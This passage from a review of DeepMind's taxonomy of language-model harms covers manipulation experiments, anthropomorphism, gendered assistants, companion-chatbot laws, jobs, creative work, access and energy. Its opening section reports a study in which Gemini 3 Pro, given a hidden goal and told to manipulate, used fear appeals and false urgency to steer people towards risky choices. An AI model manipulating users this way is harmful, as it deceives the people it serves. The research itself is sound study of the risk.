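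Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, with Weidinger as a senior author, studied manipulation in 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment. One group talked to the model when it had explicit instructions to manipulate them. A second group talked to it when it had the same goal but instructions not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

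In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. The extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. Counting manipulative phrases therefore shows developers how a model behaves but not how much it influences people, which is why Weidinger and Isaac wanted separate tests of human interaction.

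The model influenced financial choices most and health choices least, where people found it repetitive and less helpful. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a test in one country or on one topic may not reliably predict results in another. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging separately and did not test it.

### From experiments to ordinary use

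These experiments estimate how a certain kind of conversation affects the people in it, not how often harm occurs in everyday life. To estimate that rate, researchers would also need to know how many people have such conversations, how often a model tries to influence them, and how often a changed belief leads to a real loss, since a ten-point shift on a political question isn't a harm in itself.

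Experiments can exaggerate the danger. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubt that many people would otherwise have long political discussions with a chatbot. Experiments can also understate the danger, because ethics rules stop researchers from causing serious losses, and few trials last as long as a real attachment to an AI companion. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and food supplements, and did not study romance or companionship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for more research under realistic conditions, but notes that ethical concerns make it difficult.

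### Gendered assistants

Weidinger and colleagues also worried that an assistant's apparent gender or ethnicity would reinforce stereotypes. In a South Korean study they cited, all five voice assistants examined had female voices and described themselves as beautiful, which presents serving others as a woman's role. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues suggested giving assistants gender-neutral voices or many different voices.

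Fang and colleagues recently found a different harm linked to gendered voices. They randomly assigned people a chatbot with a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, and those whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it (coefficients of 0.17 and 0.16). The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds up, offering a wide choice of voices could weaken stereotypes but still leave some users worse off.

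### From filters to companion laws

To reduce human-computer interaction harms in general, the 2022 paper proposes careful product design and filtering or penalising certain outputs, such as an agent's references to a "self". DeepMind tried penalties that year with a chatbot called Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the taxonomy, described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow had rules against claiming a human identity, expressing emotions or building a relationship with the user, and training penalised replies that broke them. When people tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

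Such rules can stop an agent from lying about what it is, but they are less likely to stop people from anthropomorphising it. The chatbot in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment had similar instructions, and most users still found it humanlike, largely because of how the conversation flowed. A developer can't remove that flow without making the product worse, and 76% of the users wanted future systems to be more humanlike.

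Telling users clearly that they are talking to a machine has a similar weakness. It helps people who would otherwise be fooled, and Google researchers cited in the 2021 report had warned that people who mistake an AI for a human may disclose too much. But if the mindless effect is real, people respond socially even when they know they are talking to a machine, so a notice changes little. Participants in the trials above knew they were using AI, and many still anthropomorphised it or confided in it. These trials didn't compare people who received a notice with people who did not, so a notice may still have some effect.

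Lawmakers have adopted both remedies. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require providers to tell users they are talking to AI, protect minors, and have procedures for users in crisis. They also target false claims about licensed professional services, like the one made by the imaginary therapist in the 2021 report. Because the duties fall on providers, a company remains answerable even if its users blame the chatbot.

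Newer laws go beyond requiring notice. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the governor signed a law in October 2026 barring chatbots for minors from pretending to be human. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Brinsa's commentary, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), adds that the law restricts simulated emotions, flattery and the use of things a child has confided. These restrictions closely resemble Sparrow's rules, but they also cover the empathetic style that lowered people's guard in Zhan and colleagues' experiment.

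California's new law, signed in September, requires companies to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The bills signed that month also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Time limits make sense if heavy use causes dependence, but Fang and colleagues' trial could not establish that it does. The strictest rules protect minors, whereas that trial's participants were about 40 on average, and older participants tended to become more dependent.

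## What did they expect for jobs, creative work, access and the environment, and what do later data show?

The last area covers harms that can reach people who never use a language model, such as a novelist who loses readers to machine-written books. Weidinger and colleagues found these effects hard to forecast because they depend on the wider economy as well as the technology.

### Jobs

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to automate some paid work in customer service, translation and programming. They thought widespread unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term, judging from industrial robots and early uses of AI. They worried more that income inequality could grow even if unemployment barely changed, because the economy might gain only a few well-paid "frontier" jobs, such as research, and many badly paid "last-mile" jobs, such as checking a model's output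 for errors. Last-mile workers would learn little and could easily lose their jobs to further automation.

The taxonomy cited US government projections to 2029 for two occupations. According to copies on other websites, customer service jobs were projected to shrink by 2% (MyFuture, *Customer Service Representatives*) and interpreter and translator jobs to grow by 20% (Atlantic Health, *Interpreters & Translators*, 2021). The taxonomy used the contrast to make the point that demand for a service can grow faster than machines take over the work.

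The newer projections are worse for both occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer service employment to fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035, from about 2.67 million to 2.52 million. Only cashiers and general office clerks lose more jobs in the Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* projects growth of just 2% between 2024 and 2034. The Bureau still thinks computers can't match human translators in most cases, so the 2021 example still holds, though only barely.

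The Daily Herald, an American newspaper, reported that customer service employment fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The Bureau expects a loss of 141,800 over the following ten years, only slightly more than in that single year. Either that year was exceptional or the projection underestimates the decline. Language models may not be the main cause, since the Bureau also mentions self-service systems and mobile apps.

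### Is AI keeping young people out of work?

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. It compared occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. An update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026), reports no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

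The 19% is the gap between the two groups, not the fall in the exposed group's employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% among the exposed young workers and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19% below parity. Roughly half of the gap comes from the less exposed group's growth.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the "codified" knowledge found in textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate offers. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge from years of practice.

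This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but the researchers call it descriptive, not causal. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. Still, Stanford's institute for economic policy research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and Britain.

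Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who actually used AI, which the American study lacks. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in outcomes for people who adopted chatbots with changes for similar people who did not, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

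Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is the most direct challenge to the view that AI explains the American gap.

I don't think it settles the matter.

The Danish records end in December 2024, while the American gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. The Danish method also misses any effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If clients start translating their own documents, for example, translation agencies lose work whether or not they use AI. The two studies are therefore compatible. By the end of 2024, a Danish employer's own use of chatbots had not measurably changed how many people it employed, but AI may have reduced the hiring of young people in other ways or since then.

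*Graduating into Disruption*, a working paper that the US Census Bureau published in September 2026, covers the early careers of graduates from AI-exposed college majors. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. An unemployment rate would miss that move, since a graduate who takes a lower-paying job still counts as employed. A slump in one industry could produce the same pattern if many of the exposed graduates had trained for it.

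The largest estimate comes from the study with the weakest design. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. A trend line has no comparison group, so it can't separate these causes from AI.

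### Inequality and the quality of work

Edlich and Slok (2026) found some support for the forecast about inequality in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. Their study for the investment firm Apollo covers 321 occupations and measures exposure to AI by people's actual use of Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, but there was no detectable effect on employment. Wage growth was 10.7% lower in the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect for top earners.

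This conflicts with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found changes in employment but little change in base pay. Part of the conflict may come from the data, because total employment in an occupation can stay level while employment among its youngest workers falls. The slower wage growth may also partly be a return to normal, since low-paid Americans had unusually large raises after the pandemic.

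The forecast of a few good new jobs and many bad ones looks less accurate. The consultancy McKinsey projects nearly the opposite. About 60% of growing employment could be in the top two fifths of the wage scale, and more than 70% of declining employment could be in the bottom two fifths (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026, *Workforce in motion*). Inequality could still grow, because only about one in seven of the workers who have to move to other work could do so with little or no retraining.

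On the quality of work, Weidinger and colleagues pointed to warehouses, where robots had removed some dangerous and dull tasks but left some workers with a faster pace, less autonomy and less human contact. They feared similar effects for customer service staff. Results from the Danish survey are milder. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Some of these tasks were last-mile work, such as reviewing AI output, but others involved drafting or fitting AI into the way a team works. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots were also more likely to report greater job satisfaction. Humlum and Vestergaard's results do not include measures of pace or autonomy, so the fear about customer service remains largely untested.

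### Skills programmes and monitoring

RAISE US is a large test of the skills remedy. According to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, it started with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Training suits workers who need a new occupation better than it suits young people, if employers have stopped hiring them for what they learned in a classroom. Another course would give them more codified knowledge when they need jobs where they can gain experience. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, proposes using revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as care and education.

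Monitoring can show where people need help, though it doesn't help them directly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a dashboard that tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, with monthly updates planned. The dashboard can quickly show that a gap is growing, but it can't show why.

### Creative work

A language model can harm a writer without infringing copyright, which protects a particular text but not its ideas or style. Weidinger and colleagues called this "copyright-busting". The term comes from patents, where a company may design a drug that works like a patented one but differs enough to be legal. Similarly, a model could write a story different enough from a novelist's work to avoid infringement but similar enough for readers to buy it instead. People could always imitate each other, but a model can do it in bulk at low cost.

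They also saw a benefit, because cheaper books or teaching materials could reach more readers, just as a cheaper drug reaches more patients. Whether copyright-busting does harm overall depends on who gains and who loses, and on whether writers can still afford to produce the work that others imitate.

A US court considered a similar argument in June 2025, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its models on their books without permission. Judge Vince Chhabria reasoned that a model could harm the market for books by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copied any protected text, a theory called market dilution. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm. Another judge in the same district rejected the theory the same week.

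Market dilution would close only part of the loophole. Under this argument, a flood of competing books is a reason to forbid copying during training, but the flood is not itself an infringement. A developer who trained a model on licensed books, or on books old enough to be out of copyright, could still flood the market legally.

The Third Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled in September 2026 that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on summaries from its competitor Westlaw. Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission. The case involves a simpler kind of substitution, because the tool competes directly with the source of its training data. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves market dilution undecided.

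Readers may well accept AI writing as a substitute for an author's own. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and AI models imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked only from prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, at a median cost of $81, the experts preferred the AI's version. The experiment shows that a substitute is possible, but the readers judged short excerpts they didn't have to pay for, so it doesn't measure how many sales authors have lost.

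### Access

To benefit from a language model, people need an internet connection, a device, some skill and a model that works in their language. Weidinger and colleagues described how unequal access could reinforce itself. Developers find it easier to build products for groups the model serves well, so other groups get fewer useful products and gain less from the technology. If those groups stay poorer as a result, companies have less reason to serve them in future. Even widely spoken languages can be neglected. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, but Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it.

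Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 22.9% in the first half. In the "Global South", the share rose from 13.1% to 14.1%. The gap grew by almost a percentage point, but use grew by about 8% in both groups, so their ratio hardly changed. These figures confirm unequal use, the part of the risk that was already visible when the authors relabelled the risk "anticipated". They don't test the more serious claim that unequal use makes poor countries fall further behind.

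Inclusive design can weaken the loop at some points. Developers can collect data in neglected languages, and a voice interface can help people who cannot read. Neither helps people without an internet connection or a device, so governments and network operators would also have to act.

### Energy, water and emissions

A language model's emissions depend on how much electricity its computers use and how that electricity is generated. Data centres also use fresh water for cooling.

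A developer trains a model once, but the model uses energy every time somebody sends it a request, so a popular model can eventually use more energy in operation than in training. Weidinger and colleagues left training out of their scope and cited estimates from Amazon and Nvidia that 80% to 90% of machine-learning computing went on operating models.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. In August 2025, Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent and 0.26 millilitres of water. The number of prompts that would match GPT-3's training emissions is

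552,000,000 g ÷ 0.03 g per prompt = 18.4 billion prompts.

The same calculation with electricity gives 1,287,000,000 ÷ 0.24, or about 5.4 billion prompts. The answers differ because Google lowers its carbon figure to account for the clean energy it buys, while the GPT-3 estimate uses the grid's average emissions. OpenAI reported about 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in July 2025. At that rate, users would reach the lower number in about two days and the higher one in just over a week.

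This comparison mixes different models, companies and accounting methods, so it isn't a break-even point for any real system. Newer models take far more energy to train than GPT-3 did. The energy used by a median text prompt is also a poor guide to the energy used by long reasoning tasks, video, or agents that work for hours.

Language models have quickly become more efficient. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. But Weidinger and colleagues warned of the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency makes each use cheaper, so people use more. It is named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. After a 33-fold improvement in energy per prompt, total energy use still rises if the number of prompts grows more than 33-fold. Weidinger and colleagues gave the example of training, where developers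 might use the savings to train larger models.

Total electricity demand from data centres is rising. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI. The rise in demand does not prove the Jevons paradox, because demand might have grown without the efficiency gains. To prove it, researchers would have to estimate how much less people would have used AI if it had stayed expensive.

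More efficient model designs therefore reduce the harm of each request but may not reduce the total. Clean energy can lower emissions even when electricity use grows. Google reported that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, while their energy emissions fell by 12%, again counting its clean-energy purchases. Clean power does less to reduce water use, and a data centre that buys it may leave less for other customers if nobody builds new supply.

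A carbon price is better suited to dealing with the rebound, because a company pays more when its total emissions grow, however efficient its models are. It works only where governments set it high enough to change decisions, and it wouldn't cover water use, which needs its own limits or prices in dry regions.
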